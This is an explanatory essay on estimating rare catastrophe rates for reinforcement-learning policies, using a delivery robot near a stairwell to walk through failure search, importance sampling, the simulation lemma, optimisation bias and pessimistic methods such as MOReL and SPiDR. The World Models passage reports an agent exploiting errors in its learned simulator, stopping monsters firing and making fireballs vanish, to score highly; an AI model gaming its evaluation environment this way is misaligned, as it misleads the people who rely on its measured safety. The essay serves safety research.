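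The researchers then searched for failures instead of testing at random. They trained a network to predict the probability f(x) that an episode starting from state x would end in failure. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in training, when failures were more common. They drew 10,000 possible start states, ran the simulated humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. In a driving game, the median number needed to find a collision dropped from 1,000 to 5. The humanoid search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

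A failure found this way shows that the policy can fail in the model and gives engineers a case to study, but it does not give the failure rate. The search produced one fall every 33 episodes from a policy that normally falls once in 110,000, because it selected start states that rarely come up. A search that finds no failures does not show that the rate is low either, since it may have missed the start states that cause failures. Uesato and colleagues also reran the start states that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid, this found no failures, although the agent could still fail.

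More recent work has similar limits. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score situations by how likely a robot was to fail in them, then collected more training data from the high-scoring ones. Their final systems failed 59–67% less often than the original policies in walking and manipulation tasks. But they describe the score as a ranking, not a calibrated probability, so a situation scoring 0.8 need not lead to failure 80% of the time. The delivery robot's owners could use such scores to decide what to test first, but they couldn't average them to get a catastrophe rate.

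### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can turn a search for failures into an estimate of their rate. The owners deliberately test dangerous situations more often than they would occur, then give each resulting failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the normal probability of start state x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. The estimate is

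$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where c_t is 1 if episode t ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. On average the estimate is correct, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Suppose the floor is wet in 2% of the robot's normal episodes. The owners run 1,000 test episodes, drawing half from the normal mix and half from wet floors only. About 510 episodes have wet floors and 490 have dry ones. A fall on a wet floor has weight 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04, and a fall on a dry floor has weight 0.98/0.49, or 2. If the robot falls 20 times, always on wet floors, the estimate is 20 × 0.04 / 1,000, or about 0.8 falls in 1,000 episodes. In 1,000 normal episodes, the robot would probably have fallen once or not at all.

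However, one fall on a dry floor would have raised the estimate to 2.8 in 1,000. The 490 dry-floor episodes had no falls, but that rules out only fall rates above about 0.6%, so the low estimate depends heavily on the owners being right that wet floors are the main danger. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem in language models. If the test distribution gives too little weight to some of the failures that matter, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse, even though the test finds more failures than before.

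The choice of start states is easier to correct for than changes made throughout an episode. If the owners alter the chance of a skid at every step, they have to multiply together the weights for all 200 steps. If each weight is 1.1, the product is about 190 million.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to set q proportional to p(x) times the square root of f(x). They then checked how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and ordinary testing needed 510,000. For the driving game, they needed 750 and 11,000. The researchers knew the true rates from millions of ordinary episodes, which the robot's owners would not have. They acknowledged that if the predictor underrates some dangerous start states, a limited test will often underestimate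 the failure rate.

An estimate also needs a confidence bound before the owners can use it to approve a policy. The binomial bound does not apply because the failures no longer count equally. Dietrich and colleagues derived a replacement. They draw a share α of the test cases from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the normal distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most

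$$\hat{P} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}$$

For the 1,000 wet and dry episodes, this gives an upper bound of about 18 in 1,000, although the estimate is 0.8 in 1,000. Even with no falls, the owners would need more than 17,000 episodes in the same mix to bring the bound below 1 in 1,000, whereas ordinary testing needs 2,995. In a simulated braking task, Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound approached the true failure rate faster than the binomial bound as the number of samples grew. Their bound is therefore more useful for long runs on policies close to the limit than for a policy that hardly ever fails.

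Importance sampling can also help choose between policies. *Online Learning 2*, a post on "bandit learning with catastrophes" describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers a learner choosing from a fixed set of policies. The learner may cause catastrophes while exploring, for example because they are simulated, but must then choose a policy that almost never causes them. If it samples only ordinary situations, the number of trials it needs depends on how rare the catastrophes are. The post proposes sampling from a guess about which situations are dangerous. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that it can't underweight the real dangers by more than a known factor. The number of trials then depends on that factor instead.

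The proof also assumes that at least one policy carries no risk and that the learner knows how often each ordinary situation occurs. The post acknowledges that a good enough guess for every policy and situation may be very hard to find. The robot's owners would have to justify the guess using knowledge of the building and the robot, because any failure mode they overlooked would be missing from both the guess and the tests based on it.

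### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Some failures may be so rare that no search finds them. The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate their probability from the structure of a neural network. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes one of the center's approaches, which starts with a probability distribution over the network's inputs and approximates how that distribution changes at each layer. The distribution at the final layer gives an estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no tested input has caused one.

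The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10^18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that chance by measuring each condition separately, which takes about 3 million samples, while direct testing would need about 10^18.

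The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. For example, the delivery robot might fall only when the floor is wet and something blocks its camera, and a cleaner with a mop and a large trolley could easily cause both.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested early versions of this idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular token, or piece of text, as its next output. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that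 extrapolated from the network's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling (Alignment Research Center, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*).

The argument for continuing is that importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be practically impossible. The organisation gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible. One can still estimate the probability of each output by treating the function as random.

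*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has since presented a method that beats sampling on simple, wide networks with random weights. But those networks are untrained, and training produces the structure that could hide a rare failure. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate. For now, the delivery robot's owners would have to rely on counting falls, and use searches to find failures they can fix before the test.

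## How an inaccurate model hides catastrophes

Running 2,995 simulated episodes without a fall puts an upper bound only on the delivery robot's fall rate in the model. The real fall rate can be higher, and how much higher depends on how inaccurately the model predicts what follows each action.

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the real probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let T̂(s′ | s, a) be the model's prediction. A common measure of the error is the total variation distance:

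$$d(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

The total variation distance between the simulation and the real world is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the real robot skids on a patch of floor 3% of the time, the simulated one skids 2% of the time, and they otherwise behave the same, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose the distance is at most e for every state and action. Imagine one episode in the building and one in the model, running side by side from the same start state with the same policy. While both robots are in the same state, they choose the same action, and we can pair up the random outcomes so that they also reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The chance that they are still together after H steps is then at least (1 − e)^H. One robot can fall without the other only if they have separated, so

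$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{model}}| \le 1 - (1-e)^H \le He$$

With H = 200 and a per-step error of e = 0.001, He is 0.2. A policy that never falls in the model could therefore fall in up to a fifth of its real episodes, 200 times the tolerated rate. The middle expression, which is more exact, gives 0.181, only slightly lower.

The owners can also work backwards from the tolerated rate. If they reserve half of it for model error, the product He can be at most 0.0005, so e can be at most 2.5 in a million. They can hardly ever confirm an error that small with data. Suppose the model treats one patch of floor as perfectly safe. To rule out a real risk above 2.5 in a million there, the owners would need about 1.2 million real crossings without a fall, which would take 164 years at 20 deliveries a day with one crossing each.

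The bound is a version of the "simulation lemma", a standard result that limits the error in a policy's predicted total reward. Lobel and Parr (2024) pointed out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof keeps adding error at every step, even after the total exceeds a probability of 1. With e = 0.01 and H = 200, H × e is 2, which is too large to limit a probability, while 1 − (1 − e)^H is 0.87. They also proved that their own version is as tight as possible by constructing two environments that reach it. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it has a fixed chance at each step of dropping permanently into a worthless state. If the first is the model and the second is the real building, with a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, the robot never falls in the model but falls in 18% of real episodes.

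### One wet tile

Lobel and Parr's agent runs the same small risk at every step, but the delivery robot's risk is more likely to be concentrated in a few places. Suppose a shortcut past the stairwell crosses a wet tile, and 1% of real crossings end in a fall. The model omits these falls but is correct everywhere else. The shortcut saves time, so the policy learns to cross the tile once per episode.

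The agent's failure rate in the model is zero, so it passes every simulated test, whether the owners run 2,995 episodes or a million. Searching for rare failures and importance sampling don't help, because the model contains no failures to find. The agent's real failure rate is 1 in 100, ten times the tolerated rate.

The model would probably also look accurate to an engineer who checked only its average error. The error is 0.01 on one step and zero on the other 199, which averages 0.00005 per step, a twentieth of the error in the earlier calculation.

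Jiang, in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, gives a finer version of the simulation lemma that handles this case. It weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. If we give a fall a score of 1 and everything else 0, it becomes

$$|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{model}}| \le \sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

where η(s, a) is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. For the tile, this is 1 × 0.01, or equivalently 200 × 0.00005. Both equal 0.01, which is exactly the gap between the two rates. The simpler bound has to use the largest error anywhere, 0.01, and so allows a gap of 0.87.

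The owners can count the visits η in the model, since the inequality holds with visits from either environment. They can't see the errors d, but knowing the visits reduces the real-world data they need. If a policy crosses the tile once per episode, an error of 0.0005 there uses up half of the tolerated rate. Confirming that the error is no larger takes 5,990 real crossings without a fall instead of 1.2 million. That is still 300 days of deliveries, and it is enough only if the model is right about the rest of the building.

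The weighting also means that the same model can be good enough for one policy and dangerous for another. Early in training, the robot might cross the tile in one episode out of 50. Its real fall rate from the tile would then be 0.0002, a fifth of the tolerated rate. Once it crosses the tile in every episode, its real fall rate is 0.01, ten times the tolerated rate, but its fall rate in the model is still zero.

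### Why training finds the errors

Training favours actions that score well in the model, whether they are good or the model overrates them. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) analyses the resulting overestimate of the agent's performance, which it calls the simulation optimisation bias.

They train a policy on n versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn physical parameters such as masses and friction. This technique is known as domain randomisation. Let J(θ) be the expected score of policy θ over all possible versions, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average score in the n versions drawn. For any policy chosen in advance, Ĵₙ(θ) is correct on average. The bias is

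$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \ge 0$$

To see why it can't be negative, let θ* be the policy with the highest expected score. In any set of n simulators, the best score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. Averaging over all the sets that might have come up gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}_n(\theta^*)\right] = J(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

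This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. The bias is positive whenever some sets of simulators make another policy look better than θ*.

Suppose a robot can choose among 20 routes, and on each one it falls twice in 1,000 episodes. The model's estimate of the fall rate for each route is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in 1,000, independently of the others. Every estimate is right on average. But the robot takes the route with the lowest estimate, and the chance that all 20 estimates are too high is about one in a million. The chosen route will therefore almost certainly appear to meet a limit of 1 fall in 1,000 episodes, while its real rate is twice that. A neural network can represent far more than 20 policies, so training has many more chances to select one whose risk the model underestimates.

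Muratore and colleagues proved that the bias shrinks or stays the same as training uses more versions of the simulator, and they based a stopping rule on an estimate of it. Testing the finished policy in newly drawn versions also helps, because they won't share the chance errors that made the policy look good. However, J is an average over simulators, so it matches the policy's performance in the building only if the building resembles the versions that the engineers draw from. If the tile is dry in every version, testing in a thousand new ones won't reveal the mistake.

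*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example with a learned model. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a video game, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and fitted a model that predicted the next frame in compressed form and whether the agent would die. The agent then trained entirely inside the model. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

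| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the policies with almost perfect scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. As with the wet tile, the danger was missing from the model, so the agent never learned to avoid it.

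In earlier experiments, the agent found errors that took more effort to exploit. It learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting or made a fireball disappear as it formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the agent had been asked to score highly in the learned model and had done so. Ha and Schmidhuber add that their agent could read the model's internal state, roughly as if a player could see the game engine's memory, and this made the model's errors easier to find.

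Raising the temperature made such tricks harder, and at 1.15 the agent did better in the game than in the model. But the researchers knew 1.15 was the best setting only because they had run the policies in the real game. The robot's owners can't compare settings by sending several policies past a real stairwell.

### Careful data and the states near danger

A learned model may lack the wet tile because the people recording its data steered around it. Even if the data includes 50 crossings of the tile, and 1% of crossings end in a fall, there is a 61% chance that none of the recorded ones does. In that case, nothing in the data would lead the model to predict a fall. The owners would need 299 crossings without a fall to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. If the data includes no crossings, the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates from other floors, most of which are dry.

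Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied how the source of the data affects agents that train inside a learned model. They used DreamerV3, an earlier algorithm in the same series as Dreamer 4, on 31 simulated tasks that included walking robots, robot arms and simple games. They compared three agents:

- The Active agent collected its own data throughout training.
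- The Passive agent had all of the Active agent's data from the start but collected none itself.
- The Tandem agent received the same batches of data as the Active agent in the same order. It differed only in the random initial weights of its networks.

The Passive and Tandem agents did worse than the Active agent in many of the tasks, even though all three learned from the same recordings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop that only the Active agent has. When its model overrates part of the environment, its policy takes it there, and the data it collects corrects the model in the next round of training. The other two agents have data only from places the Active agent's policy visited, so if their own policies drift towards something the model overrates, no new data arrives to correct it.

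In a maze task, only the Active agent learned to reach the goal. The median location on its final route had 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's route and 37 for the Tandem agent's. In one frame, the ball was in an unfamiliar part of the maze, but the Passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball close to the goal. In several other tasks, the Passive and Tandem agents also kept predicting high rewards for episodes that earned little.

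Passive agents trained only on the second half of the Active agent's data, recorded when it was already fairly competent, scored lower than those trained on all of it. This is a problem for owners who plan to train on expert drives alone, since an expert rarely shows what happens after a mistake. Data from deliberate exploration helped, and on a difficult running task a mixture of exploration and ordinary task data worked better than either alone. But collecting exploration data near a stairwell would require someone to gather it close to the edge.

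Passive agents largely recovered the Active agent's performance when 10% of their data came from their own episodes. In another version, an agent collected new data only when its model's error on its own episodes was more than 1.35 times the error on the recordings. This reached similar performance with an average of 5.67% new data, ranging from 0.5% in Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task where an arm moves an object.

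These experiments measured scores, not catastrophes, and each result averages only three training runs. The model was also only part of the problem, since some Passive and Tandem agents did much worse than the Active agent even when they used its model. A model can be accurate along the routes one policy takes and unreliable along another's, so the delivery robot's owners can't reuse an accuracy check from an earlier policy.

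### Failures when the model is correct

A policy can fail in a new place even if the model has no errors. The bounds above compare the two environments from the same start states. If the building has layouts that never came up in training, a low catastrophe rate in the training layouts is little evidence that the policy will be safe in the new ones.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested this on small grids, each with one goal and one cell of lava. Stepping on the lava was a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. Only the layout changed between grids. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into the lava on some new ones, and a standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The paper cites earlier work in which 10,000 training environments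 were enough for perfect results on similar grids.

Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained networks reduced the number of catastrophes, as did adding a blocker trained on catastrophes from the training grids. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over pools of lava, the researchers trained five agents on each of four sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels.

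Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. On the grid, the lava is one step away from the mistake, whereas in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in mid-air. Disagreement among the five agents did help predict a fall one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when predicting 10 steps ahead.

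Unlike the wet tile, this problem shows up in simulation. The owners can keep some floor plans and obstacle arrangements out of training and measure the catastrophe rate on those. A policy that has memorised its training layouts will probably fall more often in the new ones.

### Shorter predictions and real corrections

The bound grows with the number of steps, so one response is to predict fewer steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) starts each simulated run from a state recorded in the real environment and follows it for only k steps. For k = 5 and e = 0.001, the error is at most 0.005 instead of 0.2.

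The first bound in "When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) gives the best guarantee when k, the number of steps in each model run, is zero, which means not using the model at all. This bound makes a very pessimistic assumption about how fast the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. In the paper's experiments, the error grew more slowly for models trained on more data. A bound that used the error under the current policy could then justify short model runs.

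In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, single-step model runs gave much of the benefit, and the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15. Runs of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. The policy's scores in the model closely tracked its scores in the real environment, so the researchers saw no sign of model exploitation on this task.

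Short runs would limit how far errors build up during the delivery robot's training, but they wouldn't remove an error that occurs in a single step. A run that starts beside the wet tile and crosses it would still end safely in the model. Janner and colleagues' algorithm also kept collecting real data with its latest policy, so it could correct its model. The delivery robot could correct this error only by crossing the real tile.

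Jiang showed that, in the worst case, having an inaccurate model might not reduce the amount of real data an agent needs. In his example, an agent has to find the only gate in a long row of obstacles, and an episode ends if it hits one. The model's only error, in a single state and action, is to show the gate as another obstacle. The agent doesn't know where the error is, so it has to try the obstacles one by one, as it would without a model. The number of real episodes this takes grows in proportion to the length of the row.

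Jiang then found conditions under which an imperfect model does help. The model must remain optimistic, meaning that the best policy in the model scores at least as well as the best policy in the real environment, no matter how many of the model's errors the agent has corrected. The agent must also alternate between planning in the model and acting in the real environment. Jiang proved that data collected beforehand, without consulting the model, can't guarantee the same saving.

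When both conditions hold, the number of real episodes depends on the number of errors in the model rather than the size of the environment. If the engineers can't edit the simulator, the agent can end a simulated episode whenever it reaches a state and action where real data have shown the simulator to be wrong. The number of episodes in this guarantee grows with H²/ε³, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in average score. For H = 200 and ε = 0.001, that factor alone is 40 trillion. Jiang notes that better guarantees may be possible, but this one doesn't help with rare falls in practice.

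Optimism has a more basic problem for the robot's owners. It helps an agent learn by sending it to places that the model overrates, where real experience corrects the mistake. Because the model overrates the wet tile, the robot would try the short cut, fall about once in 100 crossings, and eventually learn that the tile is dangerous. In Jiang's analysis, a fall loses at most one episode's score and provides useful data. Owners who can't accept the fall need a model that errs toward pessimism by predicting danger where it has little data.

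## Making the model's estimate err towards caution

A pessimistic model is more likely to overestimate a policy's catastrophe rate than to underestimate it. Owners who rely on one will reject some safe policies, but they will approve fewer dangerous ones. The most direct way to make a model pessimistic is to have it treat any state for which it has little data as a catastrophe, like a fall to the bottom of the stairwell.

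### Counting unknown states as falls

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, turned this idea into an algorithm for agents that learn only from recorded data:

1. Fit a model to the data.
2. Label each pair of state and action as known or unknown. A pair is known if one can guarantee that the total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality is at most α.
3. Add an extra state called HALT. Every unknown pair leads to it, the agent can never leave, and it loses κ points at each step.
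4. Train the policy in this altered model.

Suppose rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, κ equals R_max, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. If the model has the right start states, any policy's expected score J satisfies

$$J_{\text{altered}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

When α is small, the altered model can therefore overestimate a policy's value only slightly. It can still badly underestimate the value of a policy that soon reaches unknown pairs.

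The delivery robot's owners can adapt this to catastrophe rates. They count an episode as a fall if the robot falls or takes an unknown step, and call the share of such episodes p_altered. In the side-by-side comparison of the building and the model, the two runs now separate with probability at most α on a known step. On an unknown step, the altered model records a fall whatever happens in the building. It follows that

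$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{altered}} + H\alpha$$

The policy that takes the short cut over the wet tile had a failure rate of zero in the original model. If the crossing counts as unknown in the altered model, the policy's failure rate there is 1, and it fails in its first test episode. The real rate is 1 in 100, so the estimate is 100 times too high, but it leads to the right decision. Further training in the altered model would teach the robot to go round the tile.

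The term Hα covers errors on known steps and is no smaller than the earlier bound He. With an α small enough for the tolerated rate, the owners would need over a million clean crossings of a patch of floor before they could call it known, so almost the whole building would be unknown.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues replaced the guarantee with ensemble disagreement. They trained four networks on the same data from different initial weights and, for each state-action pair, measured the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions. They labelled the pair unknown if that distance exceeded a threshold, which they tuned. The threshold doesn't correspond to a particular α, so the owners can no longer get a number from the theorem.

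The researchers tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots. When they trained policies in an ordinary learned model, performance could collapse after a few hundred updates, which they attributed to model exploitation. In the altered model, policies improved steadily and never scored much higher there than in the "real" simulator. This is good evidence that pessimism reduces overestimates of average reward, but the experiments did not measure rare falls.

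How the dead end is scored also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ends the episode at an unknown pair with a reward of zero instead of a penalty. A delivery robot trained this way would lose only the reward for one parcel by taking an unknown step, so its owners would have to count those episodes as falls themselves.

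### Adding a cost for disagreement

A threshold treats a slightly uncertain step and a wildly uncertain one alike if both exceed it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL with another algorithm, MOPO, which reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the uncertainty. The same idea works for a safety cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

For the delivery robot, c is 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, v is the disagreement about the next state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The owners compare the expected total of c̃ over an episode with their limit. By the visit-weighted bound, this total is at least the real catastrophe rate if λv(s, a) is at least the model's error d(s, a) at every step the policy takes.

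That condition is hard to meet without penalising everything. The error on the wet tile is 0.01, so the penalty there must be at least 0.01. But a 200-step route around the tile can meet a limit of 0.001 only if its penalties average at most 0.000005 per step, so the networks would have to disagree about 2,000 times as much on the tile as on ordinary floor.

### Taking the worst rate across many models

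The owners can run the policy in many plausible models and use the highest catastrophe rate as their estimate, instead of measuring disagreement. If one of the models matches the building, the real rate can't be higher than this estimate.

Ordinary domain randomisation averages over the simulators, which can hide a high failure rate in one of them. Suppose the owners have 20 simulators, and the policy falls only in the one with a wet tile, in 1% of episodes. Its average failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, but its worst rate is ten times the limit.

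To show with 95% confidence that the policy's fall rate is below 1 in 1,000 even in the worst simulator, the owners need 2,995 episodes without a fall in each of the 20 simulators, or 59,900 in total. They don't need to correct for running 20 tests, because the policy has to pass all of them. However, a policy that falls once in 10,000 episodes in every simulator would complete all 59,900 without a fall only 0.25% of the time, so longer tests that allow some falls are more practical.

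Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the worst case when designers don't know the set of possible environments during training. They proved that there is some distance δ such that a policy that is safe in every environment within δ of the training environment is also safe in the real one. The proof assumes that the training and real environments have the same actions, that the real states map onto the training states without losing information relevant to safety, and that the possible environments differ by a bounded amount. The required δ depends on the real environment, so the simulator alone isn't enough to calculate it.

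The researchers tried to increase the δ their agents could tolerate by disturbing the agents' actions in training. They added random noise to the actions, trained an adversary to push the agent towards high costs, or rewarded the agent for varying its behaviour. This could help with the wet tile even if every simulated floor is dry. If random steering errors sometimes send the simulated robot over the edge, it can learn to keep its distance. The researchers report that agents trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transferred with no safety violations. But the theory links the size of the disturbance to δ only in special cases, so they had to choose the size by experiment.

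The worst environment in a sample is often an outlier, which makes the estimate unstable, so Zubia and colleagues also averaged over a chosen share of the worst environments. Averaging is less cautious for a catastrophe limit, because the average can be acceptable when the worst environment is not.

### How SPiDR works

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines domain randomisation with a cost for disagreement, and needs no real data for training. It starts from a standard constrained problem, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget d.

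They first bounded how far simulation can underestimate that cost. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real dynamics, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones, so a prediction off by a centimetre adds much less to the bound than one off by a metre.

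Nobody can calculate this distance without real data, so SPiDR uses differences among simulators as a substitute:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the current state and action to n further randomised simulators and record the next state from each.
3. Calculate the variance of each component of the next state, such as position or speed, and add these variances together to get v(s, a).
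4. Add λv(s, a) to the cost of that step.
5. Train the policy with any standard constrained algorithm, keeping the same budget d.

The budget doesn't change, but uncertain steps now use up more of it. A policy can stay within it by avoiding those steps or by lowering its other costs.

The paper also includes a small example in which ordinary domain randomisation fails even though every simulator is nearly right. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there 51% of the time and the second 50%. In reality, the figures are 52% and 51%. If the budget allows the agent to reach that state 51% of the time, it picks the first action for its higher reward. That uses the whole budget in simulation, so the agent exceeds it in reality.

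SPiDR might also choose the wrong action here. The simulators are identical, so their predictions vary only because outcomes are random, and this variance is almost the same for both actions.

### What SPiDR's theorem assumes

The main theorem is that a policy that satisfies the tightened constraint in simulation also satisfies the original constraint in reality. It holds if such a policy exists, the distance between simulated and real dynamics is finite, and expected future cost changes at a limited rate between nearby states.

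The last assumption causes difficulty near a stairwell. If the chance of a fall rises from 0 to 1 over one centimetre, an error of one millimetre in the robot's predicted position can change that chance by 10 percentage points. The penalty has to be large enough to cover that change.

The theorem also uses the true distance between simulation and reality, whereas the algorithm uses v. A second theorem connects the two. With high probability, the largest distance between any simulator and reality is at most

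$$k_1\,v(s,a) + k_2\,\varepsilon + \frac{k_3}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{k_4}{n}$$

The last two terms shrink as n grows, apart from slow logarithmic factors in the constants, but k₂ε doesn't. Here ε is an upper limit on the difference between the real dynamics and the average of the randomised simulators, measured by KL divergence. The theorem also requires a bounded state space and some minimum spread in the simulators' predictions. Because of that minimum spread, a large enough λ can cover k₂ε, but the owners would need to know ε to choose that λ.

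The wet tile breaks these assumptions if every simulated floor is dry. The KL divergence is infinite when something that can happen in reality has zero probability in the simulators, so no finite ε exists. The simulators may also make identical predictions about the tile, in which case v is zero there and the penalty stays zero however large λ is. If the engineers include wet floors among the random parameters, the predictions for the tile vary and the penalty can work.

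### The two real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other and cause a fall or damage. Each policy had five real-world trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

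SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on both robots. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards, so an engineer looking only at reward would have missed the violation. On the car, SPiDR also performed better at the task because its slower policies didn't overshoot the target.

The researchers compared SPiDR with two other approaches on hardware:

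- RAMU, a method that trains in one simulator but evaluates policies cautiously, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of Go1 trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison favours SPiDR because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomisation, which the researchers think explains most of the failures.
- On the car, they kept ordinary domain randomisation but trained with a stricter budget of 7.5 or 0. This lowered the real cost but not enough to satisfy the constraint. With a budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in training.

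These trials are too few to establish a low catastrophe rate. With 95% confidence, ten trials without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 26%, and 50 would rule out only those above about 6%. The constraint also limited an average cost that a policy could incur many times in one run. The results therefore show that SPiDR can reduce frequent, measurable violations on real machines, but they do not show that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 episodes.

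### Evidence outside the assumed range of models

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) object that SPiDR's guarantee depends on the assumed set of simulators and applies to the training procedure, rather than certifying a particular policy in a particular building.

Outside that set, the evidence is experimental. SPiDR trained agents on six simulated tasks and tested them in simulators with differences that training had left out. For example, it trained a four-legged robot with fixed friction and body density, then varied both in testing. It trained a car without tyre forces and tested it with them. Its method met the constraint in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single simulator failed in all six. On the car, where the training and test simulators used different equations, SPiDR's was the only method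 that met the constraint.

Widening the range of random parameters didn't achieve the same result. The researchers widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car trained with ordinary domain randomisation still violated its constraint.

The penalty seems to have worked because states that are sensitive to one physical parameter are often sensitive to others. In a pole-balancing task, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where almost any small disturbance can topple it. A robot braking near a stairwell is similar, since a change in friction, weight or motor strength could send it over the edge. But varying those parameters wouldn't reveal a loose stair rail that gives way under the robot's weight.

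### Choosing the size of the penalty

For their own robots, As and colleagues first measured the typical size of v in simulation. They picked a range of λ that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then tested policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the measured cost was close to the budget.

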